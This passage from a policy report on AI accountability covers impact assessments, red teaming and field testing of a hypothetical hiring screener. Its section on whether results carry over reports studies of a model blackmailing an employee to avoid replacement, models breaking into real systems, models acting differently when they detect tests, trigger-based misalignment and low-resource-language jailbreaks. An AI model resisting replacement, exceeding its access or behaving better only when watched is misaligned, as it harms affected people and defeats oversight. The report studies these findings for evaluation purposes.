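Markets probably work best where the buyer suffers the loss and can measure it. A company soon notices if its coding assistant keeps breaking its software, for example. Markets work much worse when the losses are hidden and fall on people outside the contract. Even expert buyers can be slow to react, as hospitals were with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Disclosure duties like Colorado's can make existing law more effective for people outside the contract, because a rejected applicant who learns the product's name and version at least knows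 whom to investigate. But these duties do not pay for the investigation or help the applicant collect from a bankrupt vendor.

### Intended use and narrow paperwork

Colorado's defence for unintended uses is reasonable in principle. If a vendor tests its product for office jobs and an employer uses it to choose surgeons, the employer should bear most of the blame. The defence also lets employers know that they take on extra risk when they ignore the instructions. But a vendor could exploit it by describing its product as narrowly as possible while still profiting from wider use.

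The statute offers some protection against this, because a developer can be liable if the use matches any item on the list. A vendor whose manual mentions only office jobs cannot rely on the manual if its advertisements promise help with every vacancy, or if it configured the product to rank candidates for promotion. But the list does not include uses the vendor merely knows about. A vendor that knew from its records that half its customers used the product for promotions might still have a defence, as long as it had never encouraged that use.

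Suppose use for promotions would cause 80,000 of harm among the vendor's customers, and proper testing would cost 30,000 and prevent all of it. The vendor could instead forbid the use in its terms at almost no cost. If nine in ten customers obeyed, 8,000 of harm would remain and the ban would be the better choice. If one in ten obeyed, 72,000 would remain and the vendor should have done the tests. An intended-use defence gives the vendor the same reason to choose the ban in both cases.

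The EU's Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider a product's *reasonably foreseeable* use when they decide whether it is defective, as Blycha and colleagues note. A vendor that expects customers to ignore its instructions therefore cannot rely on the instructions alone. Blycha and colleagues add that in negligence law a company generally has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. A vendor that sells software for ranking people can foresee discrimination, even if it does not know about a particular employer's cut-off.

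Foreseeability is harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, because the developer can foresee almost any use in a general way. If that were enough for liability, the developer could be liable for harm from almost any use. A better test, as with duties to prevent harm, would be what the developer could have found out with reasonable effort and whether it could have acted on it. For example, a developer that saw thousands of résumés arrive with requests for a score could at least warn the customer or require human review. If it had instead published the model's weights, it could do neither, so its responsibility would depend more on what it tested and disclosed before release.

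## Impact assessments when the use is not yet known

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so before release it has to do most of its work for the people the model may affect. The usual method is an *impact assessment*, a structured, documented inquiry into whom a system may affect, how, and what will be done about it. Data & Society, a US research institute, distinguishes this from an audit in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023). An audit of the screening product would check whether it ranks résumés as the vendor claims, while an impact assessment would examine what happens to the applicants. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because it doesn't know whether the people affected will be applicants, patients or tenants.

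### The steps and where they fail

Official forms differ in their details, but most follow roughly the same eight steps.

| Step | Vendor of the screening product | Developer that does not know the use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system and its purpose | Ranks applications for office jobs | Fails: the developer can describe only the model |
| 2. List the people affected | Applicants and recruiters | Fails: the list would include almost everyone |
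| 3. Identify harms | Lower scores for people with career gaps | Works for dangerous abilities, but not for most harms that depend on context |
| 4. Judge likelihood and severity | Uses tests and customers' figures | Likelihood mostly fails, and severity is a rough guess |
| 5. Choose measures | Rewrites the instructions, limits the cut-off | Works for safeguards in the model and terms of use |
| 6. Decide whether to go ahead | Weighs the remaining harm against the benefits | Works only for harms bad enough to outweigh almost any benefit |
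| 7. Publish | Works | Works, but readers must guess what applies to them |
| 8. Revise | When the product or its customers change | Works for changes to the model, but not for new uses |

Most of the later failures follow from the first two. As in the earlier dosage example, a developer that doesn't know whether a hospital will use its model cannot honestly give a single failure rate in step 4.

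Severity also depends on the place. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety evaluations come from Western settings and may miss harms elsewhere. OpenAI's safety framework counts economic damage as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, while Ireri and colleagues use 5 per cent of a country's GDP. In a country with a GDP of $20 billion, a loss of $1 billion would meet their threshold but fall far below OpenAI's.

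### Ways round the missing purpose

A developer can assess classes of use even though it cannot assess every use. One class is ranking people for something scarce, such as jobs, university places or social housing. The developer can extend the earlier paired-résumé test to other kinds of application, and the results would help vendors it has never heard of. It makes sense to group uses by how the harm happens rather than by industry, because a hospital might use one model both to answer dosage questions and to screen nurses' applications. Some uses will still not fit any class.

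The developer can also state its assumptions and forbid some uses. "A person reads every application before rejection" is a useful assumption, unlike "customers will act responsibly," because an employer can check whether it is true. But Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may choose a context narrower than the real one and so leave out risks. According to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), a bill introduced in Washington State would have guarded against this by requiring public agencies to describe a system's reasonably foreseeable capabilities outside the use they proposed.

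It is often better for the developer to assess the model and the deployer to assess the application, so that neither has to guess what the other knows. But the developer's findings have to reach the deployer in a usable form, which the accountability horizon makes difficult when there is a vendor between them.

Finally, lawmakers can name events that force a new assessment. Data & Society suggests that one such event could be building a model into a system for a specific use. It adds that the event must come early enough for the assessment to change the design, since critics of privacy assessments complain that companies can leave them until just before launch. The event should also be easy to notice. A new underlying model or a new type of vacancy qualifies, but "a significant change in risk" does not, because someone would have to assess the risk to notice the change.

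### Three documents for the screening product

The screening product needs three assessments, because the vendor makes decisions that neither the developer nor the employer controls. With invented results, they might contain the following:

| | Developer: the model | Vendor: the product | Employer: the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Training, abilities and classes of use tested | Model version, scoring instructions and intended purpose | Vacancies covered, a cut-off of 70 and what happens below it |
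| People affected | Groups the model may treat differently when it ranks people | Applicants for office jobs, including those with career gaps | 600 applicants a year, about 30 of them with gaps |
| Findings | A two-year gap lowers a score by 4 points out of 100 | New instructions reduce the penalty to 1 point | A tenth of applicants would score 70 to 73 without a penalty |
| Measures | Warning to customers that rank people | Approval only for cut-offs from 40 to 80 | Monthly check of a sample of rejected applications |
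| New assessment | New model or new class of use | New model, instructions or type of job | New type of vacancy, different cut-off or warning from the vendor |

The effect of the developer's 4-point penalty is hard to judge without knowing how many applicants score close to the cut-off. This employer has 30 applicants with gaps each year, and the penalty would push about three of them below the cut-off of 70. The vendor's new instructions reduce the penalty to one point, which would lower that number to 0.75 a year if scores are spread evenly from 70 to 73. That is too few for the employer to notice, but if all 40 of the vendor's customers were like this one, 30 people a year would still lose their chance of an interview. The vendor would have to decide whether to remove the last point.

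### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's main requirement for deployers is the *fundamental rights impact assessment*. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* page gives the text of Article 27 of the AI Act, which applies to three groups:

- public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk system;
- private organisations that provide public services, such as schools or hospitals, and use the same systems;
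- companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

A city council using the screening product would therefore have to complete an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though its applicants would face the same risk.

The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. It has to describe:

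1. the procedures in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the groups of people likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks to them, taking account of the provider's information;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

It then sends the results to the regulator using a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. The amendments by the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament let deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already have to write. Like the Act's other duties for recruitment, this one applies from December 2027.

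Article 27 leaves the assessment of unknown uses until a deployer has chosen one. The Act's introductory recitals, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, justify this on the usual ground that deployers know the context best. That is sensible, but a deployer has to update its assessment only when it considers that something has changed, and a council that doesn't know its vendor has switched models has no reason to update. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment or the provider's own, which saves work but could lead to a lot of copying.

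Many organisations do not seem ready to carry out impact assessments. The EU's rights agency interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to the agency's own summary, FRA (2025). They were generally aware of privacy and discrimination but overlooked other rights. Companies that sold tools for judging children's reading, for example, often failed to consider the right to education. Several groups have tried to help. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, for instance, divides the work into five phases and is mainly for public authorities.

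### Canada's scoring tool

Canada has more experience with a compulsory form. Its federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts about 97 covered institutions and lists a résumé-screening tool among its examples. The duty applies even if the software only gives an official a score or summary to consider. A department could not avoid it by giving the score no more weight than other factors, as employers can under New York City's hiring law. The scheme does not cover private companies.

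The form is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page explains the scoring:

1. Add up the risk points, to a maximum of 169. Questions about data (55 points) and impact (52) carry the most weight.
2. Add up the points for protective measures, to a maximum of 77.
3. If the measures earn at least 80 per cent of their maximum, deduct 15 per cent from the risk score.
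4. Convert the result to a percentage of the maximum risk score. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

A screening tool with 90 risk points would score 53 per cent and fall into Level III. With 62 points for protective measures, its risk score would drop to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. With 61 points it would stay at Level III. One point can matter because the level determines what the department must do. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied before amendments in June 2025 required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and required the Treasury Board's approval for Level IV systems. It did not require a peer review at Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps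 officials manage a workload of claims put it in Level I, with 30 risk points under an earlier version of the form.

A serious weakness of the tool is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for protective measures, which then earn no credit, but for risks it means a department can get a lower score by knowing less. If a vendor refused to explain its training data and this removed 8 of the 90 points, the system would score 82, or 49 per cent, and fall to Level II. A better rule would count unknown risks at their highest value, or at least require departments to publish both totals, which would give them a reason to press vendors for answers.

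Canada handles timing better, because departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second version. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The government's guide on scope treats a new group of clients, a different service or an upgrade in analytical ability as significant, but not security patches or minor retraining. A new underlying model could count as either an upgrade or minor retraining, so a department would need to compare the old and new models' scores to tell which.

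### Methods for imagining harms

An impact assessment form doesn't help much if the people completing it can't think of the possible harms. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested a tool for generating more ideas. It takes a description of a planned use and combines common AI failures, such as a false alarm, with each group of people involved. It turns each combination into the beginning of a short story, and paid online workers and a language model then describe the harm that might follow.

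Across five planned uses, this produced 4,113 examples of harm, and the workers and the model together gave a more varied set than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals found harms among them that they thought they would otherwise have missed. They also warned that someone has to review all the suggestions. With about 820 examples per use, even a minute on each would take nearly 14 hours. The tool also starts from a planned use, which is a problem for a developer who doesn't yet know what the use will be.

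For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society. The harms and benefits in the stories varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, which is a good reason not to leave the task of predicting these effects to engineers. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), the same researchers collected stories about generative AI and the news from 119 people, including news consumers, technology developers and content producers. Ordinary people may describe uses that a developer never planned, but they are less likely to foresee technical faults, such as a misread date field.

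Language models can also draft the assessment. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found that only 14 per cent of model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, mentioned risks, and 96 per cent of those copied text from a small set of other cards. Their tool searches existing cards and reports of real incidents, then drafts a list of risks for a particular use. In a first study, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard model cards. In a second, with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, the reports encouraged people to choose models more carefully. The tool is useful against copying, but it is likely to be weakest on harms that have never happened because it draws on past incidents.

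For those harms, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and that insurance experts independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

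The argument for including such events is partly arithmetic. If known kinds of incident happen once every two years and cost 2 million each, the expected loss is 1 million a year. An imagined disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year and a cost of 500 million adds 5 million. An analyst who used only past incidents would miss five-sixths of the total. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model, but its practical value depends on whether experts can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent one.

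None of the studies with participants checked whether the harms people imagined later occurred. They show that these methods can produce longer and more varied lists of harms, which is useful, but not that the lists include the harms that matter most. Groups can also act out an imagined incident, which tests their plans as well as their ability to imagine harms.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

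Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to predict from past cases. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, estimate the probability of each step, and combine these probabilities with the severity of the outcome. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to general-purpose AI.

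This version of the impact assessment starts from the system rather than its intended use. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each of these, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They then trace a path from the system to the harm and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. They record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

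A developer that wanted to assess the effect of career gaps might use these invented bands for the coming year:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| A large vendor uses the model for hiring | 10% to 100% |
| The penalty survives the vendor's tests | 1% to 10% |
| It costs 10,000 to 100,000 applicants an interview before anyone finds it | 10% to 100% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a probability of 0.01 per cent, and multiplying the highest gives 10 per cent. The expected number of applicants harmed is therefore between 1 and 10,000. If the developer learns that a large vendor is already using the model for hiring, the lower end of that range rises to 10. The range is still very wide, though it slightly overstates the uncertainty, because all three estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The middle row might be more useful to a developer, because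 it suggests finding out how well vendors test their products.

The method suits nuclear plants better because engineers can divide a plant into valves and pumps with known failure rates. As Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can divide a neural network this way. They also choose to cover many risks roughly rather than study a few precisely. This seems right when the use is unknown, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement. The method's main benefit may be that critics can see and dispute the assumption behind a reassuring total.

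### The charge that assessments are paperwork

The company that writes an impact assessment usually wants to go ahead with the product. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that assessments should make companies think about harm early enough to prevent it and leave a record from which policymakers can learn. Selbst expects the profit motive and the fear of liability to weaken the first aim, because companies have wide discretion over how they carry out assessments. The second aim can succeed even if compliance is incomplete. Data & Society adds that a regulator that deals only with developers may come to depend on them to define and measure harm.

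The copied model cards suggest that this criticism is fair, at least for voluntary documents. There is less evidence on compulsory assessments by private companies, partly because Colorado repealed its requirement before it took effect. Supporters of assessments usually propose publication, outside participation and independent review as remedies.

Publication lets outsiders challenge a weak assessment. Data & Society points out that even an assessment covering only narrowly chosen uses can start an argument about whether the developer tested enough. When EPIC compared five existing or proposed schemes in 2023, only Canada's tool and the Washington bill provided for full public disclosure. Publication works best when the document contains claims that others can test. An employer with a few paired résumés could show that a vendor's "1-point penalty" is really 4 points, but nobody can disprove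 a commitment to fairness. But lawyers may remove anything damaging from a public document. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the assumptions, test results and decision, and show the internal discussion only to the regulator.

Consulting affected people can reveal harms that the company overlooked, but it is often optional. According to the AI Act's recitals, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wanted public consultation on the Article 27 template. A firm with 40 employees can hardly consult carers' charities about every piece of software it buys. The screening vendor could consult them once for all its customers, and would probably learn more.

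Independent review is the most direct way to address a conflict of interest, and FRA concludes that self-assessment works only with oversight from expert bodies that have enough money and staff. In Canada, a department's own answers determine its system's impact level, which in turn determines the amount of peer review. A department that underestimates the risk may therefore also escape the review that would have caught the mistake. Random checks of low-scoring systems would help, but a reviewer who receives only the document can judge its reasoning, not its figures. Someone has to run the product to find out whether a career gap lowers an applicant's score by 1 point or 4.

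## Red teaming and testing in the place of use

The paired-résumé test can measure the screening product's penalty for a career gap because someone already suspects that penalty. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, can also find faults nobody has thought to list. It comes from cybersecurity, where companies pay specialists to break into their networks. A company can learn a good deal about a product from red teaming, but much less about uses the testers did not try.

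### How an exercise runs

Suppose the vendor of the screening product hires a red team before its first sale to a large employer. The vendor and the testers first agree on the scope: which version to test, which harms matter, what kind of attacker or careless user to imagine, and what the testers must not touch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI teams copy this step from cybersecurity, where the testers and the host organisation also agree in advance how to report findings. The scope should depend on how the product is used. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from the Microsoft red team's tests of more than 100 products, and the first is to understand what the system can do and where people apply it.

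The vendor then chooses the testers. Its own engineers know the product best, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that in-house teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. For this product, a sensible team might include a security specialist, a recruiter, an employment lawyer and someone who has returned to work after caring for a relative. People are better at finding new kinds of failure, while software can try thousands of variations on a known one. The testers record every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones, with the product's version and settings.

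Next they rate each fault by how much harm it could do, how easily it occurs and how many people it could affect. Suppose the product confuses two applicants' employment histories about once in 20 runs. This is a nuisance if a recruiter reads every application, but serious if the software sends automatic rejections. The vendor cannot give the fault one accurate rating without knowing how the customer uses the product, so it should rate the fault separately for each use.

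Several companies might be able to repair the fault. The vendor could change its instructions, the integrator could send one application at a time, or the developer could retrain the model. Whoever makes the repair, the testers should then repeat the original test enough times to tell whether it worked. If the fault occurs once in 20 runs on average, ten clean runs are weak evidence of a repair, because there is a 60 per cent chance of that result even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The testers should also check ordinary applications, in case the repair has broken something else.

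Follow-up is the easiest part of red teaming to neglect. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* finds that AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms, and *Organization Matters* (2025) stresses the need for agreed follow-up, such as disclosure and repair. The vendor could name a manager who must either fix each serious fault by a set date or explain in writing why not, and could send customers a list of any remaining faults.

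### Testing a model, a product and a use

| Object of the test | Who can test it | What the test can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, or anyone with access to the model | Whether the model tends to mark down career gaps | The vendor's instructions and the connected software |
| Product | The vendor, or an outside firm with its permission | Whether the finished ranking marks them down | The employer's applicants, cut-off and recruiters |
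| Product in real use | The employer, with help from the vendor and integrator | Whether good applicants with gaps get interviews | Effects that appear only across many employers |

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current red teaming focuses too much on models and too little on how they behave inside applications and affect people. Public weights only partly solve this because, as Neumann and Singh point out, an auditor can inspect an open-weight model in detail but still not see the software around it.

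A study of a real hiring tool shows how much a test's result can depend on whether researchers assess jobs together or separately. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the recommendations one vendor's tool made on about 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that the tool seemed to pass the four-fifths rule when the researchers pooled all the jobs, because high recommendation rates for some jobs offset low rates for others. When they examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

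The vendor could therefore have published an accurate, reassuring figure for its product that was wrong for many of the employers using it. The researchers also found that people who applied for several jobs were rejected from all of them more often than they would have been if each decision had been independent. Only the vendor could have seen this pattern, so testing at each employer would not be enough either. The study covers the tool's recommendations, not the employers' final decisions, so it cannot show how often recruiters corrected the tool.

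### What a clean result proves

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 in 10,000

A quick way to get the same answer is to divide three by the number of trials. If customers have ten million conversations with the product, a test with no failures is still compatible with about 3,000 failures in those conversations. There may be far fewer, or none, but the test cannot show that.

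Even this bound depends on three assumptions.

The trials have to be independent. If the testers wrote 100 questions and made 100 slight variations on each, the result may be worth little more than 100 independent trials, for which the bound is 3 per cent.

Tests also have to resemble actual use. In the earlier dosage example, a test of 10,000 typical questions from the public would include only about 100 on drug doses, so even if the test found no failures, the failure rate on doses could still be 3 per cent. In the hospital, the overall rate could then be 1.5 per cent, 50 times the bound the developer reported.

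Finally, the bound holds only if the person or program marking the answers catches every failure. If half go unnoticed, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

Red teamers choose their attempts for their chance of success, so their results don't give a failure rate of this kind. If five skilled people find nothing in 200 hours, that is some evidence that a similar attacker would need longer, but it is little evidence of how an attacker with more time or better tools would do. For example, someone who can automate an attempt that works once in 10,000 tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 10,000 tries.

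### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried to combine several kinds of test in a programme called ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application had to handle at least one of three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks:

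- *TV Spoilers* asked the application to discuss a series without revealing the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- *Meal Planner* asked it to respect dietary needs, as a stand-in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias.
- *Pathfinder* asked it to plan travel, as a stand-in for confident false statements.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In "model testing", an engineer ran a fixed script on the complete application, not just the model. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications as they might at home, for instance to plan a trip they wanted to take.

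Any adult living in the United States could sign up for the red teaming, and Kennedy and colleagues put enrolment at 457. The scores that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) present in *Branching Out* draw on far fewer people: 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and expert judgements of 196 sessions. They combine the experts' judgements with the testers' own answers to questionnaires, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier. These are the results for three of the applications:

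| Test | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The columns cannot be compared because the applications and tasks differ. Within each column, though, the tests gave different results. The travel planner and the TV application looked safest under the fixed script, while the meal planner looked much worse under it than it did to ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that experts noticed, that the application may handle automated prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real meal planning. The last explanation seems quite likely, since all eight prompts in the script were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

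The pilot supports the claim that the tests measure different things more strongly than it supports the accuracy of any one test. The samples were small and the scores have no margins of error. In the field tests, all three applications scored about 7.4 for superfluous information, which suggests that this measure reflected the scoring method more than the products. Experts also struggled to recognise failures. In 111 of the 741 uncalibrated judgements that NIST (2025) published, annotators could not tell whether the application had broken a rule. In a smaller calibrated set, they found violations in 49 of 267 cases.

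These rules concerned plot spoilers and recipes. Deciding whether a low score for a job applicant was unfair would probably be harder.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore's pilot tested products that companies were already using or about to launch, whereas ARIA used invented tasks. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began the pilot in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the main rules were that the tests had to cover the whole application and that the tester had to be independent of the company that built or deployed it. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for outside users, and 12 of the 17 had a human in the loop.

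Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate or incomplete output was a concern in 15 cases, far more than any other risk. The testers seldom used standard benchmarks, because a general set of questions cannot test whether a chatbot has understood a company's own documents. They wrote new tests instead, and 13 of the 17 pairs found it difficult to obtain or create suitable data. Many needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a medium-sized company could spare but a firm with one personnel manager probably could not.

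Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends how closely to follow up each patient. Its tester, Softserve, checked the facts the application extracted as well as its final recommendation, then ran those facts through the decision rules in the medical guideline. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the fault must lie in a step after extraction. This helps trace a failure to a component, provided the companies involved let the tester see the intermediate results.

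Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a similar screening tool that scores candidates' answers to three interview questions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), Fairly AI tested it by creating artificial candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers, then comparing their scores using the four-fifths rule. The scores varied between runs, so Fairly AI had to work out how many repetitions it needed. This is a good test of whether the tool reacts directly to a candidate's sex or race, but it would not detect a penalty for a style of answer more common in one group, because every group gave the same answers. Fairly AI left security out of the tests because only hiring managers see the tool's scores. That seems a mistake, since candidates write the text that the tool reads and some might try to manipulate the tool.

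The pilot's organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. The report therefore offers practical lessons about testing but no evidence on how many applications failed or whether anyone fixed them. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, and 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 per cent. Catching a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the report overstates the power of testing by putting the number at about 10,000, which would give only 63 per cent confidence.

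Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent scheme in July 2025. Testing under the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, but it does not count as regulatory approval.

### Whether results carry over

A developer's test report describes the version the developer tested, and a vendor that fine-tunes the model creates a different version. In 2023 experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, though less than fine-tuning on ten harmful examples did.

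Later work found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), based on experiments first released in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a small set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In another version, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have found almost nothing. The researchers chose the questions to reveal the problem, and most vendors do not train on sabotaged code. Still, a vendor that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions cannot safely assume that the developer's test results still apply.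 It should repeat at least the main safety tests, which the developer should make available.

Testing in one language can also miss failures in others. In 2023, Yong and colleagues put the same harmful requests to GPT-4 in several languages. Fewer than 1 per cent of them succeeded in English, but 79 per cent succeeded in at least one of four languages with little training text, such as Zulu. Developers have had three years to improve on this, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can do very well on a safety test in English and still be unsafe in other languages.

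Cultural differences are harder to test, because translating the questions is not enough. In Singapore's pilot, the company Fourtitude worried that its chatbot for Malaysian public services might offend local religious or racial sensitivities, and its tester had to write new prompts to test for this. IMDA also ran a red-teaming challenge across nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages in late 2024. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises like this can supply testers who know local norms, and can help small companies that could not organise their own. A vendor that sells abroad would still have to check its own product.

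A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 an invented situation in which it could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. This is only a correlation, since whatever made the model suspicious may also have made blackmail less likely. But if recognising a test does improve behaviour, a clean result could partly reflect how artificial the test looked. Mistaking a real system for a test can also be dangerous. Anthropic's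 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, broke into real systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

Testing in the place of use reduces all these problems because it uses the real version, language and requests. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that nobody can easily train a model in advance to pass a field test, because thousands of testers will ask unpredictable questions. ARIA had only 19 field testers, too few to benefit much from this. Field tests also expose real people to possible harm. An employer could limit the risk by running the screening product alongside its recruiters for a month without acting on the scores, then comparing the scores with the recruiters' decisions. After the trial, only monitoring can show whether the results still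 hold.

### Reassurance and standards

A company can advertise that it has red-teamed a product whether it spent six months on a thorough investigation or a single afternoon. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier exercises and found no consensus on their scope, structure or criteria for success. The exercises differed in the type of attacker considered, the system examined, the testers' resources and what happened to the findings. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable but conclude that using it to answer every safety concern "verges on security theater".

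The criticism was fair in 2024, and standards bodies have only partly answered it. In April 2025, ISO/IEC, the international bodies for technical standards, registered a project on red teaming AI systems that is to cover definitions, the choice of objectives, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. Singapore has proposed a second standard, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. A working group has drafted it, but neither standard appears to be final. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives voluntary advice on how much to test and what score is good enough. In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing customised evaluations, and in September it published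 a planning manual for ARIA-style tests.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that people still hold conflicting views on what red teaming is and when it works, partly because automated versions have made it harder to distinguish from ordinary benchmarking. A buyer should therefore be wary of comparing results. If testers broke one product in 5 per cent of attempts and another in 20 per cent, the first may be safer, or its testers may have been less skilled.

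AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that some participants in Singapore's pilot want two testers who examine the same system to reach the same result. That is a reasonable aim for a fixed test, such as one using paired résumés, but a poor one for red teaming, because a second team is useful mainly if it finds what the first one missed. A standard could instead require every red team to report the same facts: the version and uses it tested, the testers' expertise and hours, the number of attempts, any unresolved faults and the uses it did not try. An employer could then see, for example, that the vendor's red team had not tested the product on applications for senior jobs, and ask for that test before buying.

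## Tabletop exercises

A vendor and an employer can test a hiring product thoroughly and still not know what they would do if it began to reject good applicants after the sale. The employer may be unsure who can switch it off, and the vendor may be unsure whether to warn its other customers. A *tabletop exercise*, a facilitated discussion in which participants act out their roles in an invented incident, is a fairly cheap way to find these gaps. It also suits products with unknown uses, because the participants don't have to predict the actual failure. For example, a vendor needs a way to reach its customers quickly whether an update harms job applicants or hospital patients.

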